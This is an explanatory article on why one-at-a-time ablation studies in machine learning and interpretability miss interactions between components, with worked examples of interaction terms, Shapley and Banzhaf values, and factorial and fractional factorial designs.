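# One-at-a-time ablations and the interactions they miss in machine learning and interpretability

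## Ablations, factors and interactions

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect on performance. In machine learning, the word covers two practices. Developers of a new model retrain it without one ingredient, such as a filter on the training data, and compare the result with the full version. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, disable one internal part of a trained network and record which abilities suffer. Both groups usually publish a table showing how much the score drops when each part alone is missing.

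An ablation table gives each part's contribution in points only if that contribution stays the same whatever state the other parts are in. Sugar, for example, makes coffee sweeter if someone stirs it but hardly any sweeter otherwise, so its contribution has no single value. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and experiments that change one thing at a time cannot detect it.

When researchers retrain a network without an ingredient, the rest of the network may learn another way to do the same job. When they instead disable a component after training, the rest of the network has already adjusted to having it. The same component can therefore look dispensable in one kind of ablation and vital in the other. Retraining also takes far more compute, because every version needs a new training run, while disabling a component only requires running some test inputs through the existing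 network.

### Training runs

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower it. The optimizer is the rule that turns these directions into parameter changes, and the learning rate sets how large the changes are. Training is very slow if the learning rate is too low, and becomes unstable or even fails if it is too high. A training run is one execution of this process, from the initial parameters to the finished network.

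Developers judge a run mostly by its validation loss, which is the loss on examples they kept out of training. For a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A lower loss is better, so removing a useful ingredient raises it.

The random seed is the number that starts a computer's pseudo-random number generator. It determines the network's initial parameters and usually the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end with somewhat different losses. This variation is called seed noise. A difference between two versions of a model means little if it is no larger than the seed noise. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that even two runs with the same seed may diverge, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different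 order each time.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text (usually earlier ones), and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Heads and blocks add their output to the list rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

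Every later component reads from this sum, so an attention head can affect the final answer either directly, through what it adds to the sum, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and blocks do. At the end of the stack, the model converts the sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit receives a higher probability. Interpretability researchers often measure a behaviour by the difference between the logit of the right answer and that of a plausible wrong one.

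Researchers can disable a component in several ways. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. Later layers may never have received zeros from that component during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the usual level and removes only what was specific to the current text.

Activation patching uses two inputs. A researcher might run a model on a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, save the output of one attention head, and insert that output when the model runs on the same sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

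### Factors, main effects and interactions

The same statistical terms apply to both practices. A factor is anything the experimenter can set, such as the optimizer, whether a data filter is used, or whether an attention head is on. A configuration is one combination of settings for all the factors, and a run executes one configuration with one seed. In a one-at-a-time ablation, every changed configuration differs from a reference configuration in a single factor. The design is called leave-one-out if the reference is the full system and each comparison removes one part, or add-one-in if the reference is the bare baseline and each comparison adds one part.

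Take two parts, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0), and write y(a, b) for the average result of a configuration. Thus y(1, 0) is the result with A present and B absent. The effect of A without B is y(1, 0) − y(0, 0), and the effect of A with B is y(1, 1) − y(0, 1). The main effect of A is the average of these two numbers. The interaction is the difference between them:

I = [y(1, 1) − y(0, 1)] − [y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)]

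I is symmetric in A and B, so B changes the effect of A by the same amount that A changes the effect of B. Some textbooks divide the expression by two, which only changes its scale. When I is zero, the effects are additive, and the gain from both parts together equals the sum of their separate gains. If a higher y is better, a positive I means that the parts reinforce each other, and a negative I means that they partly interfere or are partly redundant. The signs swap if y is a loss. An interaction can also be strong enough to make a helpful part harmful, which is called a sign reversal.

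The formula needs all four configurations. Leave-one-out omits the bare baseline, y(0, 0), and add-one-in omits the full system, y(1, 1). Researchers often have the missing number from the main comparison between their system and the baseline. With three or more parts, however, the baseline and full-system results are not enough to tell which pairs interact.

Whether two parts interact, and how strongly, also depends on the scale of measurement. If each part cuts the loss by a tenth, whether or not the other is present, their effects are additive on the logarithm of the loss but slightly less than additive on the loss itself.

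### Field trials, lesions and early AI

Experiments on several factors at once developed in agriculture. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert used such designs in the nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an English experimental farm. Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked there, argued for them in 1926. He thought it wholly mistaken to ask Nature one question at a time, which was the common advice in field trials, and wrote that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". He reasoned that the answer to one question may depend on another that the experimenter has not yet asked. His book *The Design of Experiments* (1935) introduced the name "factorial design" for an experiment that runs every combination of the settings. Fisher also held that such designs use the available trials more efficiently.

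Ablation comes from surgery. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals and observed which functions failed, and such lesion studies became a standard tool of neuroscience. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing the word "ablation" into the field, in a tutorial on speech understanding systems that he gave in 1974 and published the next year. Engineers had deliberately built every component of those systems, but nobody could say how much each one contributed. Removing a component would show its contribution, provided that the system could still run without it.

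The two traditions met in *Machine learning as an experimental science* (Langley, 1988), an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*. Langley took the word "lesions" from neuroscience and recommended running a learning system with and without a given component. Langley added that a component that does not aid the learning process "can be safely omitted". This inference can fail when components interact. If two components do the same job, each will seem useless while the other is present, and a developer who removes both on that evidence will leave the system unable to do that job.

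Langley's editorial also explains how an experimenter can repeat the one-variable comparison under every setting of the other variables, which produces a factorial design. It names interactions between two components of a learning method as one thing to look for, and Langley expected the most surprising and interesting results in machine learning to take the form of interactions. Seed noise in neural networks has since made repeated observations and statistical tests necessary. Langley thought they seldom would be, because experimenters control both the algorithm and, with artificial data, the environment.

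Later in 1988 Langley and Dennis Kibler expanded the editorial into a workshop paper. Performance comparisons between algorithms soon became common, helped by a shared collection of data sets at the University of California, Irvine. Factorial designs did not become as common.

### Current practice

In the 2026 guide, Krishnamachari describes an ablation study as removing or replacing one component at a time, and gives three patterns. Two are leave-one-out and add-one-in, which most papers use. The third, the component swap, replaces a part with a simpler or off-the-shelf alternative, and Krishnamachari considers it the most rigorous where a natural alternative exists. Krishnamachari's version of add-one-in adds the parts one after another and keeps them in. Each gain is measured on top of the parts already added, so if the parts interact, a different order will give different gains.

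A separate chapter of the guide, on experiments with several factors, warns that one-at-a-time sweeps cannot detect interactions and recommends factorial designs. The chapter on ablations calls for several seeds and confidence intervals, and cautions that a clean ablation does not prove the components independent, but it does not repeat the recommendation to use factorial designs. A student who reads only that chapter will learn that components may interact but not how to test whether they do.

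The norm of ablating one component at a time can also appear as an explicit instruction in automated research software. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of cooperating language models that plans experiments, runs them and writes the paper. The system distils experience from earlier projects into short rules and retrieves them for later ones. One published example, titled "Design one-factor-at-a-time ablations", starts from the full model and removes or simplifies exactly one component in each ablation, with the data, optimizer and training schedule held fixed. It ends with the instruction, "Do not combine multiple changes in one ablation, because this makes attribution impossible."

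This example applies to one type of user, a cautious scientist who wants strict controls, and not to the whole system. Its reasoning holds for a single comparison, since one run that changes two things cannot show which of them mattered. It does not hold for four runs that cover every combination of the two changes, because together they separate the two effects and measure their interaction.

Xu and colleagues went beyond the rule when they evaluated their own system. They tested versions that lacked one module and versions that kept only one or two. Even the best of these performed worse than the full system, so they inferred that the modules are complementary. But the full system would also perform best if the modules' effects simply added up. The published averages allow a better check. The store of rules raises the accuracy of the resulting methods by 0.036 when the memory module is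 present and by only 0.006 when it is absent. This suggests an interaction, but the table includes no estimate of noise, so the difference could be due to chance.

Peer reviewers also expect ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Of 50 sampled papers whose reviewers had asked for a specific new ablation, 41 added the experiment.

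AblationBench tests whether language models can plan ablations. In one task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations, which an automatic judge compares with those the authors ran. In the other, the model reads a full submission and proposes missing ablations, which the judge compares with those the reviewers requested. The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average over the two tasks. On a small set of papers from the first task, doctoral students scored about 0.65 and GPT-5.4 a little over 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the authors' ablations and penalizes other proposals.

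Of the 230 ablations in the papers, 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. The models predicted removals better than modifications. They often proposed varying a numerical setting where the authors had replaced a core component.

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a narrower task. A model receives a summary of the research and the name of one module, and must design an experiment that shows what the module contributes. The benchmark has 1,500 examples from 807 papers on natural language processing. Human experts rated the designs from 1 to 5. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts.

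Newer models have overtaken those tested in both benchmarks, so the scoring rules are now more informative about the norm than the scores are. In AblationBench's first task, a proposal counts as correct if it targets the same part of the method as an ablation in the original paper and makes a similar change. A plan to test two parts jointly therefore earns credit only if the paper also includes a joint test. Zhao and colleagues asked raters whether a design would give insight into the named module's role, whether it fitted the research context, and whether another researcher could replicate it. None of these criteria concerns whether the module's effect depends on the rest of the system.

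## What a one-at-a-time ablation measures

When parts interact, leave-one-out and add-one-in can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part, because leave-one-out tests it with every other part on and add-one-in tests it with every other part off. Splitting each result into the contributions of single parts, pairs and larger groups helps explain the disagreement.

### Results as sums of interaction terms

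Suppose a system has n parts, each either on or off, and write y(S) for the average result when exactly the parts in the set S are on. "Off" can mean that the part is missing or that a simpler alternative stands in its place, so the notation covers both the removals and the modifications that Abramovich and Chechik counted. With two parts there are four results: y(∅) for the bare baseline, y(A), y(B) and y(AB). Four other numbers hold the same information:

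I_∅ = y(∅)

I_A = y(A) − y(∅)

I_B = y(B) − y(∅)

I_AB = y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(∅)

I_A is the gain from A alone, and I_AB is the interaction from the previous section. All four add up to y(AB). *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out this two-part case as an example of the Möbius expansion, which works for any number of parts:

y(S) = Σ I_T, over all subsets T of S

I_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) y(U), over all subsets U of T

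Here |T| is the number of parts in T. With three parts, the expansion of the full system has eight terms: the baseline, three single terms, three pairwise terms and one three-way term. The three-way term measures how much the interaction between two parts changes when the third is on. The expansion requires no assumptions about the system, because it only rewrites 2^n results as 2^n terms.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) applied it to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. They treated each word of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as a part, and switched a word off by hiding it from the model. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, but the pair has a strongly positive one. The whole sentence scores +0.98. Removing "never" also removes the positive pairwise term, and the score falls to −0.96. Leave-one-out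 would therefore rate "never" as very positive, although its own term is negative.

Geneticists use the same expansion to study combinations of mutations. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, point out that the absence of pairwise terms does not rule out higher-order ones. For example, if three parts raise a score only when all three are on, every single and pairwise term is zero, and a researcher who adds parts to the baseline in pairs will see no effect.

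### Four measures of one part's contribution

Take a part i, and let C be the set of other parts that are on. Switching on i changes the result from y(C) to y(C ∪ {i}). Every term without i occurs in both results and cancels, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows, which leaves

y(C ∪ {i}) − y(C) = Σ I_T, over all sets T that contain i and otherwise only parts in C

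Four common measures of i's contribution follow from this formula:

- **Add-one-in** uses an empty C, so only I_i remains.
- **Leave-one-out** puts all the other parts in C, so it gives the sum of every I_T that contains i.
- **The factorial main effect** is the average over all 2^(n−1) possible sets C, with equal weights. A term I_T counts only when the other |T| − 1 members of T are all on. Each of them is on in half of the sets, so the term has a weight of 1/2^(|T|−1). Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value.
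- **The Shapley value**, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among the members of a group, is an average over orders. Imagine adding the parts to the baseline one after another, and average i's gain over every possible order. A term I_T counts towards i only if i comes last among the members of T. This happens in one order out of |T|, so the weight is 1/|T|.

The measures differ only in how much weight they give to each interaction term:

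| Measure | Single term | Pairwise terms | Three-way terms | Four-way terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factorial main effect | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If there are no interactions, every term after the first column is zero and all four measures equal I_i.

All four are also weighted averages of the gain from switching on i in different contexts, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, but add-one-in and leave-one-out put all their weight on one context. Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, treats the weights as a choice. Most textbooks on factorial experiments weight all contexts equally, which gives the main effect, and a different set of weights gives the Shapley value. The choice matters more as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, the context in which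 the other nine are all on has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the main effect, by the formulas in Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. A developer who intends to ship nearly the whole system may care little about the hundreds of versions missing several parts, which carry most of the weight in the main effect.

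Only the Shapley values always add up to the total gain over the baseline, because they divide each interaction term equally among its members. Summing the leave-one-out effects counts a pairwise term twice and a three-way term three times, while summing the add-one-in effects omits both. Summing the main effects counts a pairwise term once but only three quarters of a three-way term.

Subtracting a part's add-one-in effect from its leave-one-out effect gives the sum of all the interaction terms that contain it. If the difference clearly exceeds the seed noise, the part interacts with at least one other part, though the difference doesn't show which. A difference of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose that among four parts, A and B have an interaction of +5, B and C of −5, C and D of +5, and D and A of −5. Every part interacts with two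 others, but each part's interactions sum to zero, so all four measures agree for every part and the separate gains add up to the total gain.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model scores 50 with neither of two parts, 60 with A, 60 with B, and 60 with both. The parts are redundant, because either one alone gives the whole gain. The single terms are 10 and 10, and the interaction is 60 − 60 − 60 + 50 = −10. Now suppose the four scores, in the same order, are 60, 58, 59 and 66. Each part alone lowers the score slightly, but together they raise it. The single terms are −2 and −1, and the interaction is 66 − 58 − 59 + 60 = 9.

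| Measure | Redundancy: A | Redundancy: B | Synergy: A | Synergy: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 10 | 10 | −2 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Main effect | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In the redundant system, leave-one-out gives each part a value of zero, while add-one-in gives each the full 10 points. Each result is correct for the single change it measures. A developer can remove either A or B without losing points, but will lose 10 by removing both. In the synergistic system, a developer who tries each part separately on the baseline will reject both and never reach 66.

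The main effect and the Shapley value are equal here, as they always are with two parts. They divide the credit more fairly, but they can be poor guides to a decision. For example, no single change to the redundant system gains or loses 5 points.

Several recent papers compare these measures on real systems. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends existing models for new tasks, uses each model's name and description as inputs. Each input is informative alone, but their information overlaps, so leave-one-out understates the contribution of both. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which ranks the passages a language model receives as context, found leave-one-out reasonable when compute is limited but less accurate than the Shapley value.

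Sometimes one of the four configurations makes no sense. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a new data representation and a training objective that uses it. The representation may bring no gain by itself, and the objective may be meaningless without it. Someone running an add-one-in test would reject the representation and never test the objective. The interaction formula does not apply either, because the objective cannot be tested without the representation.

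Wang and colleagues also prove that the baseline and full-system scores do not determine even the sign of the objective's effect. With a baseline of 60 and a full system at 66, adding the objective gains 8 points if the representation alone scores 58, but loses 4 if it scores 70. Their automated research system, DAGLoop, therefore maps which design decisions depend on which others. It checks whether the representation has the property that the objective needs, then tests the objective with the representation in place. When DAGLoop tests a decision, it leaves off the parts that the decision does not depend on, so interactions with those parts can appear only when it evaluates the complete method. On 36 programming and model-training tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for Terminus-2, another agent that used the same language model. The two agents differ in more than their ablations,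 so the gap does not show how much this way of testing contributed.

### Why the order of rows matters

A cumulative ablation table adds one part per row, as in Krishnamachari's version of add-one-in, so an interaction term is attributed entirely to whichever of its parts is added last.

In the redundant example, whichever part is in the upper row gains 10 points and the other gains nothing. In the synergistic example, adding A and then B gives −2 and +8, while adding B and then A gives −1 and +7. The rows sum to the same total in either order, so a correct total doesn't show whether the division between the parts is meaningful.

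The problem also arises outside machine learning research. Forecasts of loan losses combine separate models of default, loss after default, and early repayment. To find which model caused a forecasting error, analysts can replace actual values with model estimates one component at a time, but the answer depends on the order of replacement, which is arbitrary. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each component's effect over all six possible orders. Ten components have more than 3.6 million orders, but a random sample of them can give an estimate.

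*LSREP* (2026) reports cumulative results for a system that gives a chatbot long-term memory. The researchers started with embedding search, added one feature at a time, and scored every version on the same 67 test questions. They found that adding keyword search can make the answers worse if nothing yet merges the two sets of results properly. If a merging step is added next, some of its apparent gain may only reverse that loss. An earlier draft called the merging method the most important component, but the researchers withdrew that claim because the confidence intervals did not support it.

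### Kinds of interaction

Suppose that the baseline scores 50, A alone scores 60 and B alone scores 55. These three numbers are everything that add-one-in provides. The score with both parts on determines how they interact:

| Score with both | Interaction | Effect of A when B is on | Effect of B when A is on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | 10 | 5 | None (additive) |
| 72 | 7 | 17 | 12 | Synergy |
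| 62 | −3 | 7 | 2 | Attenuation |
| 60 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Redundancy of B |
| 57 | −8 | 2 | −3 | Sign reversal of B |

Under attenuation, both parts still help, but each helps less when the other is on. Redundancy is the limiting case, in which a part adds nothing when the other is on. Beyond that limit, the part's effect reverses sign and it does harm. The interaction can be negative in all three cases, so its sign alone doesn't show which one a researcher has found. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which measures how robot-control models depend on their inputs, accordingly interprets a positive value as evidence of complementarity and a negative value as evidence of either redundancy or suppression.

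Although the interaction between A and B is symmetric, one effect can change sign without the other doing so. In the last row of the table, B becomes harmful when A is on, while A always helps. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and *Ensemble epistasis* distinguishes three kinds. In magnitude epistasis, only the size of an effect changes. In sign epistasis, one mutation helps in one background and harms in another. In reciprocal sign epistasis, this is true of both mutations. By this classification, the earlier example with scores of 60, 58, 59 and 66 shows reciprocal sign epistasis as well as synergy.

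Averaging a part's effects can completely hide a change of sign. If adding a part raises the score by 10 points when its partner is off and lowers it by 10 when its partner is on, the part's main effect is zero. With only two parts, its Shapley value is also zero. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures, gives an example with three features in which equal weighting cancels the effects of all three.

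A change of scale can make attenuated effects additive, so Poelwijk and colleagues stress that researchers must first decide what independent effects would look like. A sign reversal, however, survives any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

### Removing two features from an answer ranker

Researchers who have a full system can look for interactions by removing parts in pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Möbius expansion for sets of ablated components, with the intact network as the reference, so the single-component terms are the leave-one-out effects. Once some components have been ablated, the effect of ablating another equals its leave-one-out effect plus all the interaction terms that link it to the missing ones. These added terms reveal backup attention heads.

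A common way to improve a language model's accuracy is to sample many answers to the same question and take the most frequent one. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) replaced this vote with a small trained ranker that scores each candidate answer on five features. They removed each feature alone and then every pair, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

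On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, removing any single feature had little effect on accuracy. One feature, "ratio to best", divides an answer's share of the samples by the leading answer's share. Another, "shared checkpoints", counts similar intermediate steps among the solutions that reach the same answer. Removing either one made almost no difference, but removing both caused a relative drop of 5.7% in mean accuracy, averaged over budgets of 1 to 99 samples. For a ranker with a mean accuracy of 50%, that would be a loss of just under three percentage points.

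In these results, the two features look more redundant than complementary. Marina and colleagues call them complementary and conclude that the ranker relies on their combination, but if it needed both, removing either one would already have hurt it. Instead, either one is nearly sufficient while the other three features remain, and the interaction is about −5.7% of the full ranker's accuracy.

A likely reason is that both features carry information about how often the model gave an answer. The checkpoint count is a sum over all the solutions that reach an answer, so a frequent answer will tend to have a high count. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the published training settings fix a single random seed for the ranker.

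## Factorial and fractional factorial designs

A factorial design runs all 2^n configurations of n parts that are each on or off, enough to calculate every interaction term in the previous section's expansion. Every run also contributes to the estimate of every effect, so a factorial design usually needs fewer runs than a one-at-a-time comparison of the same precision. When 2^n is too large, researchers can run a balanced fraction of the configurations, but they cannot tell some effects apart.

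### Calculating effects from a table of signs

*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) works through an example with three factors and eight results. In the table below, a plus means a factor is on and a minus means it is off. Each sign in an interaction column is the product of its factors' signs, so AB has a plus wherever A and B have the same sign.

| Parts on | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Result |
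|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 2 |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 10 |
| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 8 |
| A, B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 12 |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 6 |
| A, C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 8 |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 6 |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 4 |

To estimate an effect, add the results that have a plus in its column, subtract those that have a minus, and divide by half the number of runs. This weighted sum is called a contrast. For the main effect of A and its interaction with B, the contrasts are:

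A = (−2 + 10 − 8 + 12 − 6 + 8 − 6 + 4) / 4 = 3

AB = (2 − 10 − 8 + 12 + 6 − 8 − 6 + 4) / 4 = −2

The other effects are B = 1, C = −2, AC = −3, BC = −3 and ABC = 0.

A's main effect of 3 is the average of its effects across the four settings of B and C. Switching on A adds 8 points when B and C are both off, 4 when only B is on and 2 when only C is on, but subtracts 2 when both are on. B and C show the same pattern. An add-one-in table would show gains of 8, 6 and 4 points for A, B and C, while a leave-one-out table would show that including them in the full system lowers the score by 2, 4 and 8 points. The best configuration, with A and B on and C off, scores 12.

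The AB contrast is half the interaction formula from the first section, averaged over the two settings of C. Yates (1935) explains in *Complex Experiments* that halving gives main effects and interactions the same precision and lets a researcher calculate a factor's effect in any context by adding and subtracting them. In the bare baseline, the effect of A is A − AB − AC + ABC = 3 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 8. In the full system, it is A + AB + AC + ABC = −2.

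### Precision for a given number of runs

Suppose that each run has an independent random error with variance σ², which for training runs is mostly seed noise. In a factorial with N runs, every effect is the average of N/2 results minus the average of the other N/2. Each average has variance σ²/(N/2), so the effect has variance

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

A one-at-a-time comparison of k factors has k + 1 configurations: the reference and one changed version per factor. If a researcher divides N runs equally among them, each average comes from N/(k + 1) runs, and the difference between a changed version and the reference has variance

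2(k + 1)σ²/N

The researcher can improve on this by repeating the reference more often, because every comparison uses it. With n₀ runs of the reference and n₁ of each changed version, the variance of a difference is σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), and the total is n₀ + kn₁ = N. The variance is smallest when n₀ = √k × n₁, which gives

(1 + √k)²σ²/N

Dividing these variances by 4σ²/N shows how many times more runs a one-at-a-time comparison needs to match the factorial:

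| Factors | Equal replication | Best replication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

A full factorial with five factors takes 32 runs. A one-at-a-time comparison with the same precision takes 96 runs if every condition is replicated equally, or about 84 with the best allocation of replicates. With three factors, the one-at-a-time comparison takes twice as many runs as the factorial. *Design of Experiments* (2024), in the Kirk-Othmer Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology, gives the same ratio, with 16 runs for one-at-a-time testing and 8 for the factorial.

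Even when effects are perfectly additive, so that one-at-a-time and factorial designs estimate the same quantities, the factorial design estimates them more precisely. Two fertilizer experiments that began at Rothamsted in the mid-nineteenth century illustrate why. In the wheat experiment, as Yates describes it, the estimated effect of a particular mineral salt depended mostly on a single pair of plots. In the barley experiment, the mineral treatments ran along the field and the nitrogen treatments ran across them, so almost the whole field contributed to each comparison.

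The factorial design's advantage shrinks, and can disappear, if the researcher wants a factor's effect in one context. Yates notes that the effect of one fertilizer at a single setting of another has twice the variance of its main effect. To estimate a factor's effect in the full system, the researcher must add its main effect and all its interactions. Even if interactions among three or more factors are negligible, this sum has a variance of 4kσ²/N. For five factors that is 20σ²/N, compared with 12σ²/N for a leave-one-out comparison with equal replication, so leave-one-out is more precise if the researcher only wants to know what each factor contributes to the full system.

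Yates uses a trial on peas to show what separate experiments can miss. The total yield of six plots was 317.3 pounds with no fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. If the experimenter had tested nitrogen only on plots that already had potash, and potash only on plots that already had nitrogen, they would have concluded that potash does harm and nitrogen hardly matters. Yates says the conclusion about nitrogen would be seriously wrong if the yields are roughly right. But the interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates recommended using the average gain from nitrogen, 33.7 pounds, until more trials showed a consistent pattern.

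Fisher's 1935 book gives another reason for varying several factors together, which is that a conclusion has a wider basis if it holds while other factors vary than if they are kept fixed. Walker (1938) repeats this argument for agronomists in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*. Yates imagines a researcher who spends three years testing fertilizer on one crop variety before a colleague announces that another variety is better. The researcher can reply that the new variety will probably respond in the same way, but has no experimental proof. The colleague has a similar problem, having compared the varieties at a fertilizer level that nobody will now recommend.

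### Half fractions and aliases

A fractional factorial leaves out some combinations. David Finney introduced these designs in 1945, for experiments with too many factors to run in full. Consider the half of the three-factor example in which the ABC column has a plus: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. The results are 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the estimate for A is

(10 − 8 − 6 + 4) / 2 = 0

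The full factorial gave an effect of 3 for A. In these four runs, the BC column has the same signs as the A column, so the contrast measures A + BC = 3 − 3 = 0. Statisticians call A and BC aliases. No analysis of these four results can separate them, and repeating the runs with new seeds will not help.

A short calculation gives all the aliases of a design. Let I denote a column of plus signs. Multiplying a column by itself gives I, and multiplying it by I leaves it unchanged. The chosen half has a plus everywhere in the ABC column, so its defining relation is I = ABC. Multiplying both sides by A, B and C in turn gives A = BC, B = AC and C = AB. The other half has the relation I = −ABC, and its contrasts measure A − BC, B − AC and C − AB.

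To study four factors in eight runs, the researcher writes down the full design for A, B and C and gives D the signs of the ABC column. The defining relation is I = ABCD. Multiplying by A gives A = BCD, so each main effect is aliased only with a three-factor interaction. Multiplying by AB gives AB = CD, and similarly AC = BD and AD = BC. The two-factor interactions therefore form three pairs, and the experiment measures only the sum of each pair.

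Box and Hunter classify fractions by their resolution, which is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation:

| Resolution | Aliases of main effects | Aliases of two-factor interactions | Smallest half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | 4 factors in 8 runs |
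| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

The table lists the lowest-order aliases in these half fractions. Smaller fractions have several terms in the defining relation, so each effect has several aliases. With a resolution III design, a researcher can mistake an interaction for a main effect. With resolution IV, the researcher can trust the main effects if three-factor interactions are small, and can see that some pair of factors interacts, but not always which pair. With resolution V, the researcher can identify the pair under the same assumption.

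Finney judged in a 1946 follow-up paper, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, that fractions are of little use for fewer than five factors because of their aliases. Five is the smallest number of factors for which a half fraction reaches resolution V. The 16 runs of that five-factor design provide 16 estimates: the average, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. This leaves nothing from which to estimate the noise, so the researcher must repeat some runs or know the noise from elsewhere.

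Testing a five-part system with each part and each pair of parts removed, as Marina and colleagues did with their answer ranker, also takes 16 configurations, including the full system. With one run per configuration, this method estimates each pair's interaction from four results, with variance 4σ². The half fraction uses all 16 results for every pair, so its estimate has variance σ² on the same scale. The half-fraction estimate averages the interaction over the settings of the other three parts, whereas pairwise removal measures it with those parts on, so the two methods can disagree if three-factor interactions are large.

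A fractional design tests fewer configurations, but the variance of an estimated effect is still 4σ²/N. A half fraction therefore estimates each effect with twice the variance of the full factorial, unless the researcher uses the saved runs to repeat configurations.

### Extra runs that separate aliases

When the first results are ambiguous, a researcher can add runs chosen to break particular aliases. A fold-over repeats the design with every sign reversed. This flips the sign of every main effect but not of any two-factor interaction, because the product of two signs stays the same when both are reversed.

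Reversing the four runs of the example gives the configurations with B and C on, A and C on, A and B on, and none on. Their results are 6, 8, 12 and 2, and the new estimate is

A − BC = (−6 + 8 + 12 − 2) / 2 = 6

The first four runs gave A + BC = 0, and the other four give A − BC = 6. Half the sum of these two estimates is A = 3, and half their difference is BC = −3, as in the full factorial.

Box and Hunter fit seven factors into eight runs by starting with a full factorial design in A, B and C, then giving the other four factors, D to G, the signs of the columns AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each main effect is then aliased with three two-factor interactions. For example, the contrast for A estimates A + BD + CE + FG if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Adding a fold-over, eight more runs with every sign reversed, separates all seven main effects from the two-factor interactions,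 but those interactions remain aliased with one another in groups of three.

Alternatively, the researcher can repeat the eight runs, reversing only the signs of A. The combined 16 runs isolate the main effect of A and all six of its two-factor interactions, but the other six main effects keep some of their aliases. This suits an experiment where one factor, such as the learning rate, is the likely source of trouble.

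Reversing the signs of D alone gives the missing half of the four-factor design. Reversing every sign produces runs from the same half, because the product of the four signs is unchanged. In a second example from Box and Hunter, the first eight runs give AC + BD = 1.4 and the other eight give AC − BD = 2.2. So AC = 1.8 and BD = −0.4, and most of the ambiguous effect came from AC.

Sometimes fewer runs may be enough. If AC and BD were the only possible interactions, a researcher could run one configuration from the missing half and compare its result with the prediction for each interaction. With A, B and C on and D off, the prediction from the first eight runs is 21.6 if the whole effect comes from AC and 20.2 if it comes from BD. The actual result in Box and Hunter's data is 24.2, which is closer to the AC prediction but well above both. The noise or the neglected interactions are therefore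 too large for one run to show which interaction is responsible.

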